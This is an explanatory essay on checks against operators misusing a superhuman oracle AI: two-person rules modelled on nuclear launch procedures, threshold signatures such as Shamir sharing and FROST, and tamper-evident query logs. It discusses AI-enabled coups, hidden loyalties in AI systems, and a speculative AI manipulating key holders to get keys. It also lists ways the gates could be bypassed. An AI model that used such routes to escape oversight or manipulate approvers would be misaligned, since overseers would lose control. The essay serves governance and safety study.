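# Two-person rules, threshold authorization and query logs as checks on the operators of a powerful AI

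## The power of those who question a superhuman advisor, and the checks proposed

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People have mostly discussed oracles as a safer way to build a machine cleverer than its makers, since an AI that can only talk can presumably do less damage than one that can also act. This section concerns oracles that give better advice than human experts. They raise a problem that has little to do with whether the machine itself is safe, because the operator (whoever asks the questions or runs the system the oracle sits on) can do what they like with the answers.

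Three existing practices might restrain operators. Nuclear forces follow a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present for a task, each able to spot a wrong act by the other. A cryptographic key can be split among several holders so that it works only when enough of them consent. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept an earlier summary of it detect a deletion or alteration. If an oracle used all three, a question would reach it only after other people, the approvers, had consented, and a lasting record would show who asked what.

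### What the restriction to answers leaves open

The standard treatment of oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), concluded that an AI of this limited kind might be safer than an unrestricted one but remained potentially dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the attraction. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and neo-Nazis each tried to build an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to build in its own values, and the results would differ wildly. But they would all want the same thing from a safe oracle, which is that it stay in its box and answer accurately. In the paper's phrase, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant". Since nobody has to write down a whole set of human values, Armstrong estimates that a safe oracle should be many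 orders of magnitude easier to make than a safe autonomous AI, though he cautions against taking the estimate too literally.

The same argument is alarming when we consider who operates the oracle. An oracle that comes out the same whoever builds it will serve any builder equally well. It is simple to specify because the specification contains nothing about what the questions are for. The companion paper concedes in passing that owners could use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways" and then moves on to the dangers of the machine. All the control methods it reviews target the AI, by confining it and limiting its information, shaping its motives, or trying to catch it misbehaving. The gatekeeper in this literature is a person who protects the world from the oracle, above all by refusing to be persuaded to release it, and the paper advises choosing the least corruptible one available. It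 has no method for controlling a gatekeeper who misuses the oracle.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives misuse more weight. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, reports his point that people might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. The chapter compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act on their own. Bostrom gives dependence on a single human as one reason why ranking these types by safety is harder than it looks. *From Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the same pages, describes the oracle as a source of great power that might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. The notes add that an oracle offers only limited protection against foolish use, so even a well-meaning operator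 is a risk. Bostrom also says that the protocol for choosing questions and passing on the answers could matter a great deal.

One remedy in those notes is an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts a disastrous result. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented under the reading group's summary, wanted something similar. He imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of the oracle and noted that institutions are what usually hold such people back, so he preferred an AI that could refuse a genocidal command. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block what the training misses. But they can also keep versions without these protections, known as guardrail-free models, and the operators are the people best placed to use them. Refusal is therefore a good safeguard against outsiders but a much weaker one against people who can decide whether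 the machine refuses.

An operator would keep most of the advantage of a superhuman advisor even if the advisor could not reliably predict what people will do. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that limits in the data and the nature of AI reasoning will keep even the most capable systems from solving the problem of surprise in intelligence work, and that these systems cannot substitute for strategic decision-making. He may well be right about prediction, and a plotter with such an advisor could still misjudge how the army will react. But the plotter needs only to be better advised than everyone else, and designing a weapon or finding a flaw in a computer network depends much less on guessing an adversary's intentions.

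### The people whom a seizure of power requires

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that coups need followers. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Because any of these people can refuse, go on strike or tell a journalist, the need for them spreads power through society. If AI can do their work for whoever gives the instructions, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

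The report distinguishes three dangers. A leader might replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then trust. Or a few people might have exclusive access to superhuman ability in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Only the third applies to an oracle, because the two kinds of loyalty become dangerous only once AI systems hold jobs in armies and ministries. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, and that such a system might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. An operator with sole access would have something closer to a ministry of advisers who never leak than to one brilliant adviser.

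The argument is weaker for a pure oracle, which only gives advice. The operator still needs people or machines to act on its answers, so soldiers can still refuse. But the oracle replaces the strategists, lawyers, engineers and hackers whom a plotter once had to recruit, any of whom might have balked. Losing that check is a smaller loss than the report's worst case, but probably still a serious one. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. An operator could ask an oracle which battalions to choose and how to keep the rest in barracks. The operator could also ask how to do without the remaining people. The report describes, for example, a head of state who uses AI advice to get loyal AI systems into the military.

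The checks try to restore the need for cooperation. If an operator no longer needs a staff to plan, a rule can at least require the operator to get approval before questioning the AI. This is a weak substitute, because a plotter used to have to keep many people cooperating for months, and a two-person rule adds only one person for the length of one task. Approvers are also less able to recognize a plot than staff who watched the plan take shape, since they may see only one question at a time and have to work out what it is for.

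### Who proposed the borrowing

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 15* had already made the comparison with nuclear weapons. The commenter thought that competing humans in charge of a superintelligence would need something like a nuclear trigger, which separate people must operate in unison, but asked how anyone could know that all the key holders were honest. The commenter also feared that the AI would turn the key holders against one another to get the keys.

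More developed proposals appeared in April 2025 in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper covers AI that a company uses in-house without releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, possibly with fewer safeguards than the released versions and with privileged access for some staff. If AI then speeds up its own development, a company could accumulate power that nobody outside detects until it disrupts democratic institutions. The likelihood of this is hard to judge from outside, and they admit that there is no public evidence either way on whether companies scrutinize their internal systems properly.

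They draw their remedies from how other dangerous fields, chiefly work with biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, decide who may handle what. They also cite dual control of nuclear weapons as a precedent for requiring multi-party authorization in the internal use of AI. In addition, they want tiers of access based on need and perhaps security clearance, a board and a technical team to supervise internal use, and disclosure to selected outsiders, including government agencies. Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss, so no single authorization rule has to be perfect.

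Forethought's report, published the same month, proposes similar measures out of concern about the leaders themselves. It calls for security around guardrail-free models that would hold even against senior executives, and it suggests logging use of these models and requiring permission from several parties. It also recommends that developers share their systems' capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders. If several rival institutions can consult an equally capable system, one operator's advantage shrinks even if the access controls fail. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies, but they attribute this to the scope of their report and take no position on who should intervene in the long run. Forethought also wants governments to impose the measures through procurement and law, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to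 seizing power.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a random string too long to guess, can read it. If an oracle resembles present AI systems, its core is a very large file of numbers called weights. Its owner could encrypt that file and divide the key among several people, so that nobody could decrypt it until enough of them combined their pieces, called secret shares. This doesn't protect the weights once the model is running, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them first, which leaves a readable copy in the machine.

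A digital signature also relies on a pair of keys. An approver uses the private key to produce a short string from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the string belongs to that message and that key. The check fails if even one word of the message changes. A gate is the hardware and software that passes a question to the oracle only when the required approvals are present. If the gate requires signatures on the exact wording, an operator cannot get approval for a question about a vaccine and then submit one about the virus. A signature proves that someone used the private key, but not that the approver read the question, understood it or felt free to refuse.

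A hash function turns any data, from a sentence to a whole archive, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A regulator could therefore keep the hash of a company's query log, a string shorter than a line of text, and months later check whether the log the company presents is the one it had at the time. This works only for someone who kept the earlier hash, and it can't detect a question that was never logged.

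### Six premises

The case for the checks, put as an argument, runs as follows:

1. Every question to the oracle passes through the gate.
2. Nobody can open the gate alone.
3. Approvers fail independently, so that whatever deceives, corrupts or frightens one of them leaves the others untouched.
4. Approvers can recognize a harmful question.
5. The record of questions and answers is complete, and someone reads it.
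6. The people whom the rule constrains cannot remove it.

If all of this holds, no operator can use the oracle for harm without several other people knowingly agreeing or someone finding out afterwards.

Cryptography is most useful for ensuring that nobody can query the AI alone, and it partly helps keep the query log accurate. Everything else depends on people, organisations and physical security. Someone with access to a second copy of the weights on a research server could bypass the approval system. Two approvers who have the same boss and read the same briefing may be no better than one. Harmful questions seem especially hard to recognize when the AI knows more than any of the approvers. The amount of work the AI can do makes this worse, because approvers might sign off a single innocent-looking line that starts a year's worth of thinking.

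The premises also differ in what happens when they fail. Without a reliable log, approvers can still stop a lone operator. If the approvers cannot tell a harmful question from a harmless one, a careful reader of the log might still catch the misuse later, which would help somewhat with fraud but very little after a coup. If the organisation's leaders can switch the rule off, all the other premises hold only as long as those leaders allow it.

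The arrangement must also work under time pressure. *Superintelligence 15* raises the worry that human oversight of AI may be prohibitively slow when the overseer has to understand every decision in full. The burden might be small compared with the catastrophe it prevents and still be large enough that well-overseen AIs lose out to more autonomous ones, particularly if the oversight mostly guards against unlikely disasters. Approving an oracle's questions is this kind of oversight, since it delays every question and rarely prevents harm. An operator facing an epidemic or an incoming attack will have a good reason to skip approval, and a plotter can falsely claim such an emergency.

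## The two-person rule in nuclear weapons

The American military applies the two-person rule to almost everything people do with a nuclear weapon, from replacing a part to turning the launch keys. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), as amended in 2021, requires "at least two authorized persons" to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon or on certain components. Both must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it. A specific safety rule can authorize an exception. An emergency can excuse some departures, but never firing a weapon without an authenticated order.

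### Who counts as the second person

The hardest requirement of the two-person rule is that each person be able to detect a wrong act. A sentry watching a technician rewire a warhead cannot tell sabotage from maintenance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) therefore restricts who may form a two-person team. Members must have passed the military's reliability screening, completed safety training, and been assigned to the task. They must know the task's safety requirements, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and stop and report any they see. Two people who hold only interim certification may not pair up, and someone who controls entry to an area may not count as the partner of a person working inside it.

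In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule's purpose was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. In the 2020 text, the purpose is only to "minimize and detect" the opportunities. Even "prevent", in the Defense Department's manual, means making an event less likely, without absolute assurance. The weaker wording seems right, since two people can agree to do wrong or make the same mistake.

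A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances but forbids outside signs that would identify them. An unqualified person may enter to do a particular job only when escorted by a two-person team whose members can recognize a wrong act. It is a violation for a lone person to have the chance to tamper with something, even if no tampering takes place, and everyone who notices must report it. A worker who steps into a lavatory from which he cannot reach the weapon has not violated the rule. Supervisors can apply this test without knowing anyone's intentions, so it would be useful around an oracle too.

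The screening covers everyone who handles nuclear weapons or controls access to them. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, Wiese writes that monitors look for people who are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. The programme weeds out those who might launch without orders and those who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered. An oracle's owner would want to screen out only people who might act without authorization, because a company that selected cooperative approvers would weaken its own check.

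The same rule protects secret cryptographic keys, and the military calls it two-person integrity. Keys need it because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place. For missiles, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires a two-person team to control any device that holds launch codes in readable form until the codes are overwritten, replaced or destroyed. Certified critical components can be stored in a vault without a team watching them, but each entrance then needs either two padlocks, with no one person able to open both, or one lock with two separate combinations. Motion detectors must also report to a staffed post elsewhere. An oracle's weights are more like the codes than the warheads, since one person with a few minutes alone could copy them without removing the originals.

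### A Minuteman launch

The Minuteman III is the land-based missile of the American nuclear force. Two officers sit in an underground launch control centre, some distance from the silos, and several such centres make up a squadron. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at Delta One, a centre that is now a historic site. Supplemented from the current rules and from Wiese's account, it goes as follows:

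1. The president, who alone can order a launch, gives the order. An alarm sounds in the centre and a coded message comes over the loudspeakers.
2. Both officers check that the message is authentic.
3. They open a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and take one launch key each. The crew's own locks secure this safe. A former crew member's account, which the National Park Service also publishes, describes how those locks came off at each change of crew while the officers made an inventory of the keys.
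4. The crew enable the missile with a code, a step that one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The commander reads out the characters and the deputy repeats them.
5. The officers turn their keys at the same moment. At Delta One the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Today's crews must also turn three other switches together with a key.
6. This sends one "vote" to the missiles. A second vote must come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

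In the older Minuteman II system, all this took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

The 12 feet between the switches are a crude but effective way to ensure that two people are present. Approvers who consent to an oracle's questions over a network have no such physical check. If one lends the other a password or a signing device, one person can give both approvals.

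Other crews can also stop a launch. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two centres to monitor each silo and to be able to inhibit it, meaning to send a command that blocks the launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start to inhibit at once. The rules also set a minimum of 30 minutes on a "one-vote timer", to give the other centres time to notice a single launch command and block it. The timer suggests that a lone vote might take effect if nobody blocked it in time, although an officer whom Wiese quotes says that one crew cannot launch by themselves. Both can be true if another crew is always there to object, which the Air Force goes to some length to ensure.

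When only one centre can monitor and inhibit a silo, its crew normally has to dispose of its launch codes and keep only the code for blocking a launch. Otherwise the missiles must be locked in a safe position by hand. So when a check is missing, the Air Force takes away the ability to launch. During heightened readiness, a lone centre may keep its codes for a while, but as soon as possible two full crews must share the centre and both authenticate any order. An oracle's gate could follow the ordinary case and stay shut whenever too few approvers are available.

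Having two officers present does not ensure that both are paying attention. They may sleep one at a time, but both must be awake when the code materials are out, when the blast door is not secured or, with a few exceptions, when anyone else is in the room. Senior commanders, for example, may visit while one officer sleeps only if, among other conditions, they do not know the unlock codes and have never had access to studies of how someone might launch without authority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report that two crews, at different bases in the same spring, deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept.

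### Coded locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, prevents arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code. Two people who are alone with a bomb and willing to misuse it satisfy the two-person rule, but they still lack the code, which someone else controls. Missiles and bombers have comparable systems that require a code before launch or before the weapon's arming circuits will work.

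The Department of Defense claims only that these devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, which implies that a thief with enough time and skill might get past one. Some weapons therefore have further protection, such as systems that disable critical components on command or when sensors detect tampering.

An oracle's owner could imitate the codes that lock nuclear weapons by encrypting the weights and splitting the key, but this would be weaker protection in two ways. Each code unlocks a single bomb, but once the weights are decrypted, the oracle can answer any number of questions until someone shuts it down. A bomb that disables itself is also no longer a threat, but if a server wipes its memory when it detects an intruder, the intruder may still have a copy of the weights made last month.

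### Four safeguards that people confuse with the two-person rule

People use "two-person rule" loosely for several arrangements that protect against different things. U.S. Air Force missile rules contain an example of each, though not under the names used here.

Split knowledge means that no one person holds a whole secret. The Air Force forbids any individual to have a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. It applies the same ban to the team that carries the codes and the team that installs them, each taken as a whole. The two-person rule alone would let the members of such a team copy everything together, but with split knowledge even a dishonest pair would not have enough to enable or launch a weapon.

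Separation of duties gives different parts of a job to different people. The wing's code computer calculates a check number for verifying a missile's memory. Anyone who has had access to that number may not enter the silo until the missile's own computer has produced it and someone has verified the match. Presumably this rule exists because a person who knew the expected number could tamper with the missile's computer to make it report that number. For a similar reason, an AI company would bar the engineers who write the gate's software from approving questions.

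In a four-eyes review, someone checks work that others have already done, without needing to have watched them do it. Before the Air Force tests a silo with a simulated launch, two people who did not help prepare the silo must inspect it. The inspectors confirm, for example, that the maintenance crew disconnected the first-stage ignition cable. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, the inspection has to happen again.

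A veto lets one party stop an action without anyone else's agreement, as when one launch centre inhibits another's command. If the holder of a veto is absent, actions go ahead, whereas an absent approver blocks them all. A veto over questions put to an oracle would therefore give little protection when the regulator's staff were away, unless the gate also held each question until the regulator had looked at it.

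### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, without anyone on board knowing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which an independent task force wrote for the Pentagon, the Air force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Each bomber carried two racks of six missiles. Staff at Minot decided to send a different rack because some of its parts were closer to expiry. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, which listed a rack that still had its warheads.

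Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew who opened the storage building had to check the status of every weapon inside before any other work began, a job of about 45 minutes. The crew who towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and then the aircrew each had to verify which payload was installed. None of the four groups did its check properly. The towing crew began hitching up the trailer while the initial check was still under way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that the aircrew inspected only one of the two racks, the one without nuclear warheads. The loaded bomber sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, until the convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

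The Defense Science Board found that the checks had weakened over many years. Crews at the bomber bases had overlapped steps to save time, without an adequate review of the risk. Minot had once marked racks of harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the rack. People no longer checked serial numbers and signed for bomber weapons at each handover, though they still did so for missile warheads. Some crews did not think "verify" meant going to look. Inspections had missed all of this, partly because they tested only a small part of the work. The same checklist applied whatever a missile was thought to contain, but everyone may have believed that no live weapons were involved.

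The task force attributed the lapses to a long decline in attention to nuclear work after the Cold War, a decline the Pentagon had received credible warnings about for at least a decade. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) agreed that the focus had diminished but still judged nuclear safety "sound". That verdict is generous, since four checks in a row had failed. The Air Force relieved four senior officers of command, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and withdrew one bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission.

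Plenty of people were present at each stage of the failure at Minot, so it had little to do with anyone being alone. Each group could assume that the others had looked, and they were misled by paperwork that listed the dangerous missiles as harmless. An oracle's gate would almost certainly sort questions in a similar way, with light approval for those marked as routine, so a wrong mark would remove scrutiny from the questions that needed it. The Minot crews also had an advantage over an oracle's approvers, because they could find out for certain what was inside a missile by checking it properly.

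### A launch and a question

A launch is a single act that looks much the same every time. Crews train for it every month and have never performed it in war. Any launch command without an authenticated order is wrong, so the second officer has a definite standard to apply. The officers use codes to check that the order is genuine, and do not have to decide whether a war is justified or a target well chosen.

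An oracle's operators might ask it hundreds of questions a day, on any subject and in any form, and nearly all of them would be innocent. A list of the substations that a city cannot do without is useful both to an engineer planning repairs and to a saboteur. The approver has no authentic order to compare the question with, and so must judge whether answering is a good idea. The launch procedure keeps that judgement away from the crew, which makes their task much easier. This is the main reason to doubt that the two-person rule's record in launch centres, even if it is good, tells us much about approving questions.

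Giving approvers something to check questions against could narrow the gap. Operators could declare a project and its purpose in advance, and a panel could take its time deciding whether to approve it. The approver of each question would then judge whether it belongs to the project, which is often easier than judging whether it is harmful. A plotter would describe the project as broadly as possible, so the panel would have to insist on narrow descriptions. That would annoy honest researchers, whose questions tend to stray from their original topic.

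Nuclear deterrence depends on missiles launching when the president orders it, so the system has to guard against crews who wrongly refuse. Wiese notes that several centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. An oracle doesn't need such an override outside an emergency, because an operator whose question is wrongly refused can usually reword it and try again the next day. Its designers can therefore let a single objector block a question and accept many mistaken refusals.

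### Access, questions and answers

A two-person rule could apply at three points, and the nuclear version fits access to the oracle best. Like missile maintenance, moving the weights, updating the gate's software and repairing a server are jobs with written procedures, and a competent engineer can recognize a command that copies the weights to an outside machine. The Department of Defense defines access to a weapon as close "physical or electrical proximity" that gives an opportunity to tamper with it. Electrical proximity matters more for an oracle, so a no-lone zone would have to cover remote logins as well as the machine room. However, a rule on access does not restrict what two authorized people ask the oracle once they are in.

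Harm is easiest to prevent when each question comes up for approval, before the oracle has worked anything out. But the approver also knows least at that point, because a harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer.

Approval before release lets the approver see what the operator would get, but the system must hold each answer where the operator cannot read it. The 30-minute timer is a partial model for this, because an answer, like a missile, cannot be recalled after release. However, the approvers then read everything, including any plan to seize power that they refuse to release to an operator. The Air Force is wary of letting even a wing commander who has read the studies of unauthorized launches visit a crew while one officer is asleep. An approver who has spent a year reading an oracle's most dangerous answers would know much more than that commander. Splitting a long answer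 among several readers would reduce this problem but make the purpose of the whole answer harder to see.

At Minot, crews cut corners on a 45-minute inspection, and an oracle's answer might take an expert days to follow. Reviewers who had to check every answer in full would probably start cutting corners too, so it makes more sense to reserve full review for projects that the panel has marked as risky. Since the Minot warheads travelled under a harmless label, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of answers from projects marked safe.

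## Threshold authorization: permission that needs several keys

Threshold authorization gives the gate cryptographic evidence that several approvers agreed. This allows approval over a network, where people cannot turn two physical keys twelve feet apart. The system has n named holders, and permission takes effect only when at least t of them consent. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, needs consent from any three of the five holders.

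Padlocks can do the same job, but they are practical only for very small groups. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which uses algebra instead of locks, starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. For every group of five scientists, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open, and each of the other six must carry its key. Eleven people can form 462 different groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

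### Splitting a secret among five people

A dealer can let any three of five holders recover a secret by hiding it in a parabola and giving each holder one point on the curve, because three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks two numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes the curve q(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². Arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder, so 19 becomes 2 and 32 becomes 15. The holders, numbered 1 to 5, receive the secret shares q(1) to q(5), which are 10, 2, 15, 15 and 2. The secret is q(0), which nobody receives.

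Any three holders can recover the secret, q(0), by multiplying their shares by weights that depend only on which holders take part, then adding the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, because in 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) the x terms cancel (3 − 6 + 3 = 0) and so do the x² terms (3 − 12 + 9 = 0), leaving only the secret. Their shares give 3×10 − 3×2 + 15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. Holders 1, 3 and 5 would use the weights 4, 3 and 11 and get 107, which is also 5 modulo 17.

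Suppose only holders 1 and 2 conspire. Their shares give them 3×10 − 3×2 = 24, or 7 modulo 17, so they know the secret is 7 plus holder 3's share, modulo 17. If holder 3 has 15, the secret is 5. If holder 3 has 10, the secret is 0, and the curve 2x + 8x² fits both of the conspirators' shares. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible third share, and all 17 are equally likely because the dealer chose the other numbers at random, so the two conspirators have learned nothing about the secret.

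No amount of computing power changes this, whereas ordinary encryption is safe only because guessing the key would take too long. Even an operator with a superhuman oracle could only guess. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number hundreds of bits long, which makes a correct guess extremely unlikely.

A 3-of-5 scheme survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two cannot rebuild the secret. Shamir also describes a version for a company hierarchy, which gives the president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. That may suit a company that wants its cheques signed quickly, but at an AI company it would let the president, one of the people the rule should restrain, meet the three-share threshold alone.

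### The moment when the key is whole

Shamir's main example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir says the device needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secret between uses.

The signing device needs protection against alteration because it briefly holds the entire key. An engineer who changed its software to keep a copy could then sign cheques alone, and the three executives whose cards it had read would not notice. If an oracle's gate worked this way, the person who maintained it could collect the key the first time three honest approvers used it. The dealer, who creates the shares, is a similar weak point because they have seen the secret.

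Threshold signatures let the holders produce one digital signature together without rebuilding the key, and each share stays on its holder's own device. With distributed key generation, the holders also create their shares without a dealer, so the key never exists in one place.

### Making a key without a dealer

Both procedures rely on multiplying a fixed public point B, on a certain kind of curve, by a secret number s. The multiplication is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for an ordinary computer to undo, so the result, s·B, can serve as a public key for the private key s. Anyone can also add two such results without knowing the secret numbers behind them, because a·B + b·B = (a + b)·B.

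With five holders and a threshold of three, key generation goes as follows:

1. Each holder invents a random parabola of their own, with a secret starting value.
2. Each sends every other holder one point on it in private, and publishes the public versions of its three coefficients.
3. Each recipient uses the published values to check that the point they received really lies on the sender's parabola, and objects if it doesn't.
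4. Each holder adds up the five points they now have, one of them their own. The total is their share of the group's key.

The group's key is the sum of the five starting values. If the holders had picked 4, 11, 0, 9 and 15, the sum would be 39, or 5 modulo 17, as before, but nobody would have calculated it. The public key is the sum of the public versions of the starting values, so anyone can calculate it. Without the check in the third step, a dishonest holder could hand out inconsistent points, and the others might not discover this until they needed to sign something.

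The best-documented protocol for the signing itself is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies it in enough detail for programmers to implement. The specification leaves out key generation, and an appendix describes only the version with a trusted dealer. Anyone building a gate on FROST without a dealer would have to choose a key generation method separately and check it with equal care.

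### The two rounds of FROST

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. To make one alone, a signer picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and publishes a public version of it. The signer hashes that public version with the public key and the message to get another number, the challenge. The signer then multiplies the challenge by the private key, adds the nonce, and publishes the result. Anyone can check this result against the public key, and the nonce keeps the private key hidden. If the signer ever uses the same nonce for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can work out the private key with simple arithmetic.

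In FROST the holders divide this calculation among themselves. A coordinator, which can be an ordinary server, passes messages between them.

In the first round, each participating holder generates two secret nonces and sends their public versions to the coordinator. In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the list of public nonces. Each holder checks that their own nonces are on the list, hashes the list together with the message to get a "binding factor", and multiplies their second nonce by it. This ties their contribution to this message and this group of signers, and protects against a forgery attack that worked on some earlier schemes. Each holder then adds up their first nonce, the multiplied second nonce, and the product of their weight, their share and the challenge, and sends the sum to the coordinator. The coordinator adds these sums together to complete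 the signature.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the challenge is 4 and the nonces of holders 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 12 and 4. Holder 1 sends 7 + 3×10×4, which is 8 modulo 17. Holder 2 sends 12 − 3×2×4, which is 5, and holder 3 sends 4 + 1×15×4, which is 13. The replies add up to 26, or 9 modulo 17. A single signer with the private key 5 and a nonce of 7 + 12 + 4 = 23 would send 23 + 4×5 = 43, which is also 9. The results match because the weighted shares add up to the private key. The coordinator sees only the three replies and can't work out the shares from them without the nonces.

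The signature passes the same check as one from a single signer. Two versions of FROST work with existing software for Ed25519 and Ed448, two common signature types, so the gate needs no special code to verify them. Forgery stays infeasible even if an attacker controls the coordinator and one fewer holder than the threshold requires. A single participant can still spoil a signing session by sending a malformed reply, but the coordinator can identify that participant by checking each reply separately, and exclude them next time. A failed session leaves the gate shut, so for an oracle this is mostly a nuisance. FROST offers no protection against a large quantum computer, which could work out private keys from public ones.

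RFC 9591 is an informational document, not a standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the American government, is still collecting proposals for threshold schemes. NIST (2026) published its final call in January and divides the process into previews, full packages and analysis. The third and last round of preview talks ended on 13 October 2026. NIST lists 60 preview write-ups, including one from a FROST team of 12 people and several for threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. It has not yet confirmed when the full packages are due. After a period of public analysis, it plans a report that may recommend further steps, so a finished standard is probably years away.

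### Finding out who signed

A FROST signature shows that enough holders took part but not which ones. Boneh and Komlo call such schemes private in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. In an accountable scheme, the signature identifies every signer. If three of a bank's five executives approve a transfer that turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three. Likewise, an investigator would want to know who approved a harmful question to an oracle.

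A list of participants kept by the coordinator is reliable only if the coordinator is honest. Saving the holders' individual replies doesn't prove who took part, because any three holders who pool their shares know the whole parabola and can calculate everyone else's share. In the example, holders 1, 2 and 3 could work out that holders 4 and 5 have the shares 15 and 2, and then sign in their names. Boneh and Komlo therefore require that no group of signers in an accountable scheme be able to frame another.

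In the simplest accountable scheme, each approver makes an ordinary key pair, and the gate accepts a question only if it carries valid signatures from at least t of the approvers on its list. Bitcoin transactions that need several signatures commonly work like this. There is no dealer and no shared key that anyone could reassemble, and three dishonest approvers can't sign for a fourth. The signatures take more space and more time to check as t grows, but three Ed25519 signatures total only 192 bytes, which is trivial next to the resources needed to run a superhuman AI. For approving questions, separate signatures seem better unless there is a reason to hide who signed.

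There may be a reason to keep the approvers' names secret, since outsiders could use a public list to choose whom to bribe or threaten. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise. The approvers produce an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted signature is valid without revealing who made it. Anyone can confirm that enough approvers agreed, but only someone with a secret tracing key can find out which ones. If nobody has the tracing key, those who approve something harmful stay anonymous permanently. If the operator has it, the names are hidden from everyone except the party with the most reason to pressure the approvers. Boneh and Komlo note that several parties could share the tracing key. A court and a regulator might each hold a piece, for instance, so that neither could identify the approvers alone.

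### Refreshing the shares

A thief who needs three shares can steal them one at a time, perhaps one from a phone this year, another from a laptop next year and the third from a retired approver's desk drawer. *Refresh When You Wake Up* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues, 2019), a paper on shared keys for cryptocurrency, considers an attacker who breaks into different devices over time but never into enough of them at once to use the key.

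The defence is to replace the shares regularly while keeping the key. Shamir pointed out in 1979 that this takes only a new curve with the same starting value. No dealer is necessary, because each holder can create a random parabola that starts at zero and send the others their points on it. Everyone adds what they receive to their old share. The key stays the same, since all the additions start at zero. If the holders' parabolas add up to 4x + x², the shares in the example change like this:

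| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

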